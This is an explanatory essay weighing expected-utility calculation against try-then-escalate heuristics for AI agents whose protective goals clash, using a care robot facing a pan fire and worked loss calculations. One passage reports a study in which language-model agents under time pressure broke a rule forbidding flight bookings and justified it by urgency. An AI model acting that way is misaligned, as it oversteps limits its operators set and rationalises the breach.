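# Expected utility or expert-style heuristics for AI agents facing urgent goal conflicts

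## Two ways to act when protective goals collide

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue goals people have set for it. Some agents work entirely inside computers, while others steer a robot, a car or a ship. Most of their goals are to finish a task, such as delivering a parcel or booking a journey. A protective goal is to keep someone or something from harm. An agent that works near people will usually have several protective goals, and occasionally two of them call for different actions with only seconds left to choose.

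In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, the standard way to choose under uncertainty is to estimate how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then take the action with the highest expected utility. People who handle emergencies for a living seem to decide differently. Studies of experienced fire commanders, pilots and clinicians describe them as starting with a familiar measure, checking whether it has the expected effect, and moving to something stronger if it doesn't. A designer could build either method, or a mix of the two, into an AI agent.

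### The care robot and the burning pan

Suppose a care robot is alone in a flat with a frail patient who cannot walk unaided, and oil in a pan catches fire. The robot can carry the patient out at once, but a hurried lift may break a bone. Or it can first lay a fire blanket over the pan, which may well put out the fire, but if the blanket fails, the robot will have lost time it needed to get the patient past the kitchen. It can call the fire service while doing either, but nobody will arrive before it has to choose.

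An urgent goal conflict is a situation in which serving one protective goal sets back another and waiting makes the outcome worse. Many hard cases don't meet the second condition. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a robot that reminds a resident to take medicine and then detects that the resident has not taken it. Respect for the resident's autonomy conflicts with concern for their health, but the robot can report to an off-site care worker and let that person deal with it, which there would be no time to do in a fire.

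Human emergency services are familiar with urgent goal conflicts. Nicola Power, who studied British emergency commanders with colleagues at Liverpool University, gives the example of gunmen who have attacked a train station and fled into the tunnels. The fire commander can send in responders without protective gear, who may die if the gunmen return, or hold them back while the wounded bleed. The British services' official decision model is based on two goals, "save life" and "reduce harm". Power found that the first goal directs commanders towards acting and the second towards avoiding damage, and that commanders decide later as they try to satisfy both.

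Ranking the goals in advance often fails to resolve the conflict. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, simulated an unmanned ship that must protect merchant vessels from pirates. Four attacks begin at once, and the ship can reach only one of them in time. The duty is the same in all four cases, so ranking duties cannot determine which vessel to help. The care robot is in much the same position. Even if "Protect the patient" is at the top of its list, the ranking doesn't determine whether to protect the patient from the fire or from the lift.

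A clash between a task and a safety rule calls for a different response than a clash between two protective goals. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) tested language-model agents that were forbidden to book flights but had a user who needed to be in Tokyo by nine in the morning, too soon for any train. The safe response is to refuse and explain why. Under this sort of pressure, the agents often broke the rule instead. GPT-4o, by now an old model, satisfied 71.1% of the applicable constraints under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure. In the burning flat, the robot has no safe way to refuse, because the fire grows if it does nothing. Training agents to decline when in doubt is therefore sensible when a task conflicts with a safety rule, but could do harm when protective goals collide. Special permissions for emergencies also carry a risk, because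 they give agents a reason to describe ordinary deadlines as emergencies. Jiang and Tang quote an agent that justified booking the forbidden flight by the urgency of the trip.

The two kinds can also occur together. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built a small search-and-rescue world. A user assigns the agent to save one victim, John, and the agent comes across another, Sheila, on the way. Saving John is both the assigned task and a protective goal. Entering a hazard zone breaks a rule, and every victim has a deadline.

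### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. As a formula, with A for the action and o for an outcome:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella leaves the walker dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so the expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Since 5 is more than 4, the walker should take the umbrella.

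The same entry then changes the values to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free. The order from best to worst stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the advice reverses. The care robot therefore needs more than a ranking (unhurt is better than a broken hip, which is better than severe burns). Someone has to decide before the fire how much worse the burns are than the broken hip. The robot also needs a probability that the blanket will work.

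The best-known support for maximizing expected utility is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bounded Rationality*. It shows that an agent's preferences match the ranking that some expected-utility sum would give if the agent meets four conditions: it can rank any two gambles, its rankings never go in a circle, it treats no outcome as infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses their order. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of rational choice, but a companion entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four standing challenges: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities seem the hardest of these for the robot, which may have no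 good probability estimate for the blanket. Disagreement over how to weigh pain against dignity or life could be just as hard.

Another objection is that maximizing expected utility can lead an agent to neglect a duty. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) describes a medical robot that is rewarded for tasks and penalized if its battery runs out. Recharging could have the higher expected utility even while the robot is resuscitating someone. The paper argues that such cases arise for any assignment of utilities, whereas a defender of the method would say the designer chose the wrong ones. The paper concludes that the robot also needs explicit constraints that rule out some decisions and force others.

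The choice also depends on how far ahead the agent calculates. In the rescue world of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, one agent scores a situation at 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one aboard, minus 100 for each death, with further deductions for time and exposure to hazards. This rule resembles expected utility but is simpler because it contains no probabilities. The agent makes a detour if the score just after the pickup would be higher than the current score, so it doesn't count a death that the detour causes later. In the paper's example, it detours to pick up Sheila, and John's deadline passes. The version that the paper calls "dutiful" first checks whether John can still be saved, and declines the detour.

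### Try-then-escalate

The other method is a loop. The robot recognises the type of situation, here a small pan fire with the patient in the next room, and takes the usual first measure, the blanket. It expects the flames to die down once the blanket cuts off the air, and it checks at a set point. If flames still show at the edges, it leaves the pan and carries the patient out. The trigger is the sign or time limit that ends one attempt and starts the next step. The loop may also have a ceiling, which is a measure the agent may not take even if everything before it has failed. An obvious example here would be throwing water on burning oil.

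"Try-then-escalate" is a summary label for several findings with separate origins, not the name of an established theory. One of these is satisficing, which means setting a minimum standard, going through the options and taking the first that meets it, without looking for the best. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces the notion to Herbert Simon in 1955. The rule covers when to stop searching but doesn't include checking afterwards whether the option worked.

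Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert recognises a type of situation and takes the first action that seems workable, comes closer. In the version in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), recognition gives the commander expectations and an ordered queue of further actions. One commander expected the smoke to whiten within 30 to 60 seconds, and when it did not, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Commanders also imagined how options would play out and discarded some before anyone had tried them, so the model does not require a physical trial. A 2025 review, *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, treats two further models separately. One adds that people criticise their first reading when the case looks unusual. The other describes how people perceive a changing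 scene, make sense of it and predict how it will develop.

Evidence for one part of this patchwork does not support the rest. For example, good evidence that experts recognise situations quickly would not show that the mild measure is the safe one to start with.

The word "escalation" causes trouble of its own, since people use it for three different things:

- **A more drastic measure.** The robot gives up on the blanket and lifts the patient.
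- **Slower and fuller thinking.** The robot stops relying on recognition and compares its options.
- **A person with more authority.** The robot asks a nurse or a fire-service operator to decide.

Naval rules on pirates use "escalate" in the first sense, to mean increasing force. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for robots, uses the word only for handing over to a human. It uses "recover" for cases where an attempt has failed, nothing irreversible has happened and the robot still has a workable remedy of its own. Under these definitions, a robot whose blanket has failed but that can still carry the patient out should recover rather than escalate.

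Agents can also differ in when they call a person. The agent in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) acts on its top candidate if that candidate leads the others by a wide enough margin, and otherwise asks a human to clarify. It asks before trying anything, because it is unsure, whereas the care robot calls someone after an attempt, when the expected sign is missing. The fire keeps burning while an agent deliberates further or makes a call.

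### Calculating slowly and calculating beforehand

Decision latency is the time between the agent's last observation and the start of its action. *RT-Safe* (2026) includes this delay in its test by having a delivery agent cross a simulated city where pedestrians and traffic keep moving while it reasons, so longer reasoning increases its exposure. Expected utility theory has long had difficulty accounting for the time and effort that reasoning takes. The statistician L. J. Savage pointed out that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

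A robot can follow expected utility in an emergency without calculating it on the spot. A designer can do the calculations months ahead and store the results as a precomputed policy, which is a table or rule that gives the action for each situation. The robot then only has to look up its case, and it may respond as quickly as any expert. In a comparison from the encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality, Peano's axioms are the standard for arithmetic but not advice on how to teach it. Expected utility can likewise be the standard for a policy without being the procedure that the robot runs in the kitchen.

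Jones and colleagues show how policies can be compared in advance. In another of their scenarios, an unmanned ship has urgent orders to return to base when it learns that a sailor fell overboard some way back, and its fuel limits the search. They ran 1,000 simulated cases with different safety margins and different weights on rescue and return, and compared how often each policy achieved the two goals. Under the well-balanced policies, the ship sometimes turned for home after it had spotted the sailor. A policy that never abandons a sailor once in sight achieved both goals nearly as often. The researchers could study these results without the time pressure of a real rescue, which is a large part of the case for calculating early.

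However, stored estimates go out of date. In the pirate scenario, choosing by expected gain beat two simple rules (go to the nearest ship, go to the one with the highest ransom) as long as the information was complete. Jones and colleagues then gave two of the merchant ships water cannons. An agent that still used the old estimates spent its effort on ships that could have defended themselves and left others exposed.

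Human practice does not divide neatly between the two methods either. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), based on interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians, likens them to Klein's commanders, yet one clinician says "we just go off of protocol". Other people work out a protocol in advance, so it looks rather like a precomputed policy. The two methods can also recommend the same thing. A designer who calculates the expected utilities for the burning pan may well arrive at "blanket first, then carry", along with its trigger.

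### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on this question comes from theorems, interviews, experiments and incidents. A theorem holds under its assumptions, but it does not cover a robot that has no usable probabilities. Interviews show how people say they decide. Klein and colleagues grant that introspection gives no direct access to thinking, and they were not concerned with whether the decisions were correct. Experiments isolate causes, as when Jiang and Tang removed the urgency cues but kept the same impossible journey, and the agent refused, as it should. Incidents show that a failure can happen, but not how often.

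Klein's commanders rarely reported comparing options, yet *Regulating Autonomous Agents Facing Conflicting Objectives* cites experiments suggesting that experienced British military commanders usually act as if they were maximising expected utility. Both may be true, since people can make choices consistent with maximising expected utility without calculating it. In the same experiments, however, even experienced commanders often no longer appeared rational when the immediate mission conflicted with the wider campaign.

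## When trying a mild measure first is the best policy

An agent that maximises expected utility will often start with the blanket too. Whether it does depends on six numbers and can be worked out by hand. The calculation is easier with losses than with values, and the result is the same because the action with the smallest expected loss also has the highest expected utility.

Let the mild measure cost c and work with probability p. The drastic measure costs D. It works with probability q0 if the agent uses it now, and with probability q1 if the agent uses it after the mild measure has failed. If everything fails, the agent loses a further L. An agent that goes straight to the drastic measure pays D for certain and loses L with probability 1 − q0:

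Expected loss, drastic measure now = D + (1 − q0)L

An agent that tries the mild measure first pays c for certain. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the agent then pays D and still risks L:

Expected loss, mild measure first = c + (1 − p)[D + (1 − q1)L]

Trying first is better when the second loss is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

p[D + (1 − q1)L] > c + (q0 − q1)L

The right-hand side is the extra loss from trying the mild measure first if the drastic measure always had to follow. The agent would lose c on the attempt, and L would become more likely because the drastic measure works less well after a failed attempt. The left-hand side is what the agent gets back, on average, because the mild measure works with probability p. When it works, the agent avoids both D and the risk that the drastic measure would have failed.

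### The burning pan in numbers

Suppose the blanket has a disutility of 1, a hurried lift has a disutility of D = 10, and the patient being caught in the fire has a disutility of L = 100. The blanket works with probability 0.6, and a lift works with probability 0.95 if the robot starts it now. These numbers are invented. Whoever sets D at 10 and L at 100 considers a hurried lift as bad as a one-in-ten chance of the patient being caught in the fire.

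Lifting at once has an expected loss of 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15. The expected loss of starting with the blanket depends on how good the lift still is after the blanket has failed:

| Chance that a lift works after a failed blanket (q1) | Expected loss, blanket first | Expected loss, lift at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 + 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 9 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 1 + 0.4 × (10 + 25) = 15 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 1 + 0.4 × (10 + 40) = 21 | 15 |

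The blanket is equally gentle in every row, but the rows differ in how well the lift would still work after the robot tries something else first. If the delay didn't make the lift any less effective, the blanket would be worth trying even with a one-in-fifteen chance of success. With q1 at 0.90, it needs a chance above 30%, and with q1 at 0.60, above 72%. All six inputs are estimates, and errors in them can reverse the answer.

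Besides delay, q1 may be lower than q0 because blankets mostly fail on the larger fires, where a lift is also more likely to go wrong. Suppose a lift succeeds in 99% of the fires that a blanket can put out and in 89% of the others. Then q0 is still 0.95 on average, but q1 is 0.89 even if the blanket takes no time. A designer who estimates q1 by reducing q0 only for the lost seconds will overestimate how well the lift works as a second step.

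### Late, missed and irreversible failures

Now suppose the lift's chance of success starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.01 for every second between the robot's decision to use the blanket and the start of the lift. The expected loss of trying the blanket first is then 7 + 0.4t after t seconds, which is 9 after 5 seconds, 15 after 20 and 21 after 35. If the robot cannot cross the kitchen, lay the blanket and judge the result within 20 seconds, it should not begin with the blanket. A sign that takes 30 to 60 seconds to appear, like the whitening smoke that one of Klein's commanders waited for, would come too late here.

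The robot may also misread the pan. If q1 is again 0.90 and the robot overlooks a failed blanket with probability m, leaving the patient caught in the fire, the expected loss rises from 9 to 9 + 32m. Trying the blanket first loses its advantage once the robot overlooks about 19% of failures. Mistaking a successful blanket for a failed one does less harm. If the robot does this with probability f, it lifts the patient unnecessarily, and the expected loss is 9 + 6f.

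This difference affects where the designer should set the trigger. Suppose the robot has one chance to check, and let r be the probability that the fire is still burning. Staying put has an expected loss of 100r. Lifting has an expected loss of 20r + 10(1 − r), because it incurs a loss of 10 whether or not the fire is out, and it fails in a tenth of live fires. Lifting is better once r exceeds one in nine. So the robot should give up on the blanket even when it is 85% sure the blanket has worked, which is probably earlier than most designers would guess.

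Caution about irreversible steps applies to mild measures as well as drastic ones, because some first measures do harm that the agent cannot undo. If the harm comes whether or not the measure works, it is part of c, and in this example c could rise to 7 before lifting at once became as good. If the harm comes only with failure, as when the robot tips the pan and spreads burning oil, it could reach 15 before that point. The worst case is a failure that also rules out the next option. If a failed blanket always left the route to the patient blocked, q1 would be zero and the expected loss of trying first would be 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 41. The blanket would then need to work more than 86% of the time to be worth trying.

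### Several measures

With more than two measures, the designer works backwards from the last one, a method called backward induction. At each step, the expected loss of a measure is the loss from using it plus its chance of failure multiplied by the smallest expected loss available afterwards. When nothing remains to try, that later loss is L.

The robot now also has a fire extinguisher. Using it carries a penalty of 3, because the powder is bad for a frail patient's lungs, and it works half the time on fires that the blanket has failed to put out. The lift works with probability 0.90 after one measure has failed and 0.80 after two. The robot can skip measures but cannot go back to an earlier one.

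1. After two failures only the lift is left. Its expected loss is 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, far better than giving up at 100.
2. After the blanket alone has failed, the extinguisher comes to 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 18 and the lift to 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20. The extinguisher is better.
3. At the start, the blanket comes to 1 + 0.4 × 18 = 8.2 and the lift to 15. If the extinguisher works on 70% of fresh fires, starting with it comes to 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.

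The best policy is to try the blanket first, then the extinguisher, then lifting. But if lifting has a 0.70 chance of success after two failures, the loss in the first step becomes 40, and the expected loss after the blanket fails is 23 for using the extinguisher and 20 for lifting. The robot should then go straight from the blanket to lifting. An agent need not try every intermediate measure before a more drastic one, and following a fixed order can waste time it needs for the last measure.

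Engineers face a less urgent version of this problem when they repair machines. *Decision theoretic troubleshooting*, a 1995 article by David Heckerman, John Breese and Koos Rommelse, looks for the sequence of observations and repairs that minimises expected cost and ends with a working device "or healthy patient". The classic tool is a decision tree, but these trees quickly become large. The one in *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* (1994) has twelve endings for a device with just two components. When waiting does no harm and the chances of success don't depend on the order, a much simpler rule gives the best sequence: try the measures in order of their probability of success divided by their cost, starting with the highest. Neither condition holds in a fire, so the designer needs the longer calculation.

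The designer can store the result of that calculation as a precomputed policy, as engineers have done for aircraft collision avoidance. An observer who saw the robot lay the blanket, check it and then lift the patient could not tell whether it had calculated, looked up the action in a table or copied a fire commander. An agent's trying a mild measure and then escalating is therefore not evidence against expected utility.

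### When to stop thinking

The robot could also spend time working out which measure to use before it does anything. That delays every measure, so thinking needs a justification of the same kind as the blanket. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the expected value of computation. In the simple case where gains and costs add up, it is:

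Value of further thinking = (expected value of the decision after thinking − value of the best decision now) − loss from the delay

In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure. If doctors put her on a ventilator she doesn't need, they may take a long time to wean her off it, with a high risk of a fatal disease such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and they wait, her heart may stop. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold. Further thinking can improve the decision only if it might move the estimate across that threshold.

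To use the formula, the agent needs to know how much harm a delay does. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first published in 1991) measures this with a hypothetical gamble. You imagine an instant cure that would restore your life as it was before the emergency but carries some chance of immediate, painless death. You then state the chance of death that would make you indifferent between the cure and ordinary treatment that begins at time t. That chance rises as t gets later, and the increase, expressed in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), measures the harm from delay. Horvitz and Rutledge fitted the answers with simple curves. In one, the value of treatment falls by a constant amount each second. In the other, it decays exponentially, u(t) = u(0) × e^(−kt), so it falls by a constant proportion each second.

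Their program, Protos, alternates between reasoning about the patient and checking whether another short period of reasoning would be worth the delay, and it recommends an action when it would not. One of its simplified cases is a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart, who has either heart failure or too little blood. Doctors treat heart failure by removing fluid and low blood volume by adding it, and either treatment could kill a patient with the other condition. Protos reasoned for 115 seconds and recommended treating for heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which raised the decay rate k from 0.001 to 0.008 per second, and Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. At the higher rate, treatment for heart failure keeps about 79% of its value after 30 seconds and about 40% after 115.

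Horvitz and Rutledge found cases where greater urgency led to longer thinking. As the value of treatment decays, the threshold for giving it rises, because a less beneficial treatment is worth giving only if the diagnosis is more certain. Sometimes the threshold moved along with Protos's narrowing estimate, so the right choice stayed unclear and the program kept thinking. Small changes in the decay rate could also change the recommended action. Some of the trouble arose because Protos looked only one step ahead. It could calculate several times in a row that thinking a little longer was worthwhile, while the patient's prospects kept getting worse.

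Around the same time, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general theory of such choices, rational metareasoning, which treats each computation as an action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision, assuming the agent continues in the best way afterwards, minus a penalty for all the computing this involves. When no computation has positive value, the agent stops and acts. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald applied the idea to a program for the board game Othello. It soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining far fewer positions.

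*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) later showed that an agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, since it often takes more than one computation to change a decision. It also proved that when every computation reduces utility by the same amount, the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by that amount.

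The burning pan gives an example of this limit. Suppose the robot could learn for certain whether the blanket will work, and suppose a lift succeeds equally often in both kinds of fire. It would use the blanket in 60% of cases, with a loss of 1, and lift at once in the rest, with an expected loss of 15. The average loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.6. When q1 is 0.90, the robot can achieve an expected loss of 9 without this knowledge, so knowing would reduce the loss by 2.4. If each second of thinking adds 1 to the loss, the best policy thinks for at most 2.4 seconds on average. When q1 is 0.60, the limit is 8.4 seconds, because the choice is harder to get right without knowing.

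Laying the blanket also gives the robot information, and if it works, it puts out the fire. Thinking has a different advantage. Hay and colleagues point out that the effort needed to simulate an action usually doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is. The robot can simulate throwing water on burning oil as easily as it can simulate laying the blanket, but actually throwing the water would be a disaster. So I expect thinking to help mainly with options that are dangerous to test, and a quick trial to help when failure does little harm and is easy to see.

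Language models complicate this because the cases where thinking helps most can also be the ones where it takes longest. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample. If the answer came late, the system rejected the sample. Across 1,200 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline, answers from the model's thinking mode that arrived in time gained an average of 0.05 over automatic rejection, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1. The late answers would have gained an average of 0.25 if they had arrived in time. A designer who multiplied the share of answers that arrived on time by the average gain of all answers, including late ones, would have expected about twice the benefit that thinking delivered.

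As one remedy, Barazandeh and colleagues requested a fast answer and a slower one together, and used the slower one only if it arrived in time. This gained a small amount, 0.0077 per decision, over the better single mode, and cost 1.78 times as much as the slower mode alone. The care robot can do something similar physically by laying the blanket while it works out whether to lift.

### The axioms behind the calculation

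All these calculations weigh losses by their probabilities and add them up. The standard reason for doing so is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists its four axioms: completeness (any two gambles can be ranked), transitivity (preferences don't run in a circle), continuity (no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another) and independence (mixing two gambles equally with the same third gamble doesn't change their ranking). Defenders of the axioms often argue that an agent that breaks them can end up worse off by its own standards. A robot that preferred the lift to the blanket, the extinguisher to the lift and the blanket to the extinguisher could keep switching between them while the fire grew. Philosophers call it a money pump when the agent pays for each switch, and Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*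 defends each axiom in this way.

### Can one scale hold every protective goal?

A common objection is that some protective goals don't belong on one scale. There may be no fact about how many broken hips are as bad as one death, in which case completeness fails. Or preventing a death may take priority over preventing any number of fractures, in which case continuity fails.

If the robot tries the blanket first, the patient is caught in the fire with probability (1 − p)(1 − q1). When q1 is 0.90, this is 4%, against 5% for lifting at once. The blanket is then both gentler and safer, so the robot can choose it without a scale for comparing fractures with burns. This holds as long as q1 is above 0.875. When q1 is 0.80, trying the blanket first raises the risk from the fire to 8%, but its expected loss is 13, against 15 for lifting at once. A designer who gives the fire absolute priority would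 then lift at once, while one who uses the values above would try the blanket. The two disagree only when q1 is between 0.75 and 0.875.

Where the scale does matter, absolute priority has serious problems of its own. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers how to apply absolute priority when the prioritized consideration is only probably at stake, and finds three possible answers. If any probability above zero is enough, the priority decides nearly every choice, and the robot would have to carry the patient out whenever doing so reduced the risk from fire by the slightest amount. If only certainty is enough, the priority almost never applies. The remaining answer is a threshold, say a 5% risk. Two actions that each carry a 3% risk would then be acceptable separately but forbidden together, because their combined risk is 5.9%. Huemer's own example is criminal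 punishment, where a court that convicts at any standard short of certainty will eventually punish someone innocent.

Absolute priority still has defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of decision theory that drops continuity to put avoiding catastrophes first. Critics object that it is oversensitive to trivial differences in the catastrophic outcome. The entry says such a theory may still be useful to decision-makers with limited information or computing power. A robot in a burning kitchen fits that description. A designer can justify a ceiling on these practical grounds without believing that any harm is infinitely bad.

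A designer who is unsure of the values can also use ranges. When q1 is 0.60, starting with the blanket is better only if L is below about 45. If everyone puts L between 60 and 200, they can agree that the robot should lift even if they disagree about the number. If the range runs from 30 to 200, the better action depends on L, and the designer needs a further rule. One candidate is to choose the action whose worst expected utility across the range is highest. Here that means lifting, though critics consider the rule too cautious in general.

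Comparing harms to different people is harder. A patient can say what risk of death she would accept to avoid a hurried lift, and her answer puts both harms on her own scale. The axioms of expected utility provide no way to compare her scale with anyone else's. If the robot has to choose between protecting her hip and preventing a neighbour's burns, the designer must decide how much each person's harm counts.

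## When a simple rule beats a calculation

The expected losses for the burning pan came from invented inputs. The designer of a real robot has to estimate them, often from few cases, and may not know every way a fire can develop. Artinger and colleagues use "risk" for cases where an agent knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can list the outcomes in advance. They accept that calculation is best under risk but argue that a simple rule can do better under uncertainty. Savage, who gave expected utility its axioms for personal probabilities, thought that the theory should not be applied even to planning a picnic, because too much can happen that nobody foresees. A kitchen fire falls between the two. The designer knows the main outcomes but has poor estimates of their probabilities, and may not have foreseen a hazard such as an oxygen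 bottle beside the bed.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose the robot can choose among four unfamiliar measures, each with a true expected loss of 12. Its estimates are right on average, but each has an error with a standard deviation of 4. In one fire the estimates might be 8, 11, 13 and 16, and the robot would take the measure that scored 8. Over many such fires, the lowest estimate averages 7.9, but the robot's actual loss averages 12.

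An option can have the best score because it is good or because the error in its estimate is favourable, so choosing the best score also selects for favourable errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. When the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the winning estimate is too favourable by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

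The effect also occurs when some options are better than others. The winning score is at least as high as the best option's score, which is correct on average, and the chosen option's true value can't exceed the best option's. So on average the winning score is never too low. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) show that when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still 0.54 standard deviations too high on average. When the values are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Errors that the options share do less damage because they leave the ranking much the same. For example, if the robot misjudges the size of the fire, all its estimates may shift together.

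Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that an overly favourable estimate does not necessarily lead to a bad choice. If four measures are equally good, the robot loses nothing by picking the one with the lowest estimated loss. It does worse when it compares rough estimates with a good one. Suppose there is also a familiar measure whose expected loss the designer knows to be 10. In 77% of fires, at least one of the unfamiliar measures will have an estimate below 10, and the robot will reject the familiar measure even though it is better. Its average loss is then about 11.5, compared with 10 if it always used the familiar measure.

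The maximiser's reply is that the robot should have corrected its estimates before comparing them. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the agent already knew about options of that kind, using Bayes' rule. In the simplest case the correction is:

Corrected estimate = usual loss + w × (raw estimate − usual loss), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is how much the true losses of such measures vary, and e is the typical size of the estimation error. Suppose the usual loss is 12, s is 2 and e is 4. Then w is 0.2, and a raw estimate of 8 becomes 11.2. The robot now abandons the familiar measure only if a raw estimate falls below 2, which happens in about 2% of fires.

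This correction works well if the designer knows s. If the designer thought that such measures varied a lot and set s at 8, w would be 0.8. The raw figure of 8 would become 8.8, and the robot would pass over the better measure in 71% of fires, almost as often as with no correction. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks, "Where do you get these pdf's?", referring to the probability distributions that the correction needs.

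Ben-Haim's alternative is to set the worst acceptable result and choose the option whose estimate can be furthest off, relative to its uncertainty, before the result becomes unacceptable. Suppose the highest acceptable loss is 15, the familiar measure's estimated loss is 10 with an uncertainty of about 1, and an unfamiliar measure's is 8 with an uncertainty of about 4. The familiar measure can tolerate an error of (15 − 10) / 1 = 5 times its uncertainty, while the unfamiliar one can tolerate only (15 − 8) / 4 = 1.75 times. The robot doesn't need to know how good such measures usually are, but someone has to set the limit, and that can change which measure the rule chooses. With a limit of 10.5, it would choose the unfamiliar one.

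### Predicting better with less

Suppose the designer has records of 40 pan fires, five for each of eight combinations of pan, oil and stove. The blanket's true success rate is 50% for four of the combinations and 70% for the other four. The designer can estimate a separate rate for each combination or use all 40 fires to estimate one rate for all eight.

The single rate will be around 60%, so it will be wrong by about ten percentage points in every combination. The separate rates are right on average, but a rate based on five fires can jump from 40% to 80% after two lucky outcomes. The average squared error is 0.046 for the separate rates and 0.016 for the single one. With 400 fires, the separate rates have the smaller error, 0.005 compared with 0.011 for the single rate. The errors are equal at about 160 fires.

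Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the standard statistical breakdown to explain results like this:

Prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across many samples of data. Variance measures how much the method's predictions change from sample to sample, and noise is what no method can predict. The single success rate has a squared bias of 0.010 and a variance of 0.006. The separate rates have no bias, but their variance is 0.046.

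Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves matched the samples better, but a fairly simple one, a degree-4 polynomial, was best at predicting other days. They then made up a temperature pattern from a degree-3 polynomial. A degree-2 curve predicted it better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the pattern exactly.

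The best-known rule in this research, take-the-best, predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. It checks the available clues in order, starting with the most reliable, and bases its prediction on the first one that differs between the two. Across 20 data sets, it predicted new cases better than multiple regression, which weighs all the clues. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. Counting the clues for and against, with equal weights, also beat regression.

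It is less clear how far this carries over to emergencies. Artinger and colleagues report a comparison over 63 data sets in which the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the data grew. That can take a long time. The standard optimising method would need about 250 years of stock data to beat a rule that ignores all past prices and divides money equally among 25 assets. But the methods compared with simple rules in these tests learned only from the sample. An agent that starts with good knowledge of fires has less to estimate, so its variance should be lower.

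Most of the tests also score predictions and count every mistake equally, while a protective agent has to avoid some mistakes much more than others. Artinger and colleagues describe a rule for the Bank of England that is closer to the agent's situation. It applies three checks to a bank in a fixed order and marks the bank as vulnerable if it fails any of them. If the bank's leverage ratio is below 4.1%, for example, no other information is used. The rule misses few vulnerable banks but gives more false alarms. With thresholds estimated from data, it predicted better than a standard statistical model, and it did better still when experts chose the checks and their order.

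A maximiser can accept all of this. The robot could use the single success rate for the blanket and then choose the action with the smallest expected loss. Statisticians often add bias to their estimates on purpose to reduce variance. The bias-variance argument is therefore an objection to elaborate estimates, not to weighing outcomes by their probabilities once the agent has simple, stable estimates of them. Artinger and colleagues answer that nobody can calculate how much to simplify without knowing the truth the estimates are meant to approximate. They recommend testing rival methods on new cases, which seems right, but minimising expected loss can be one of the methods tested.

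### When "good enough" loses little

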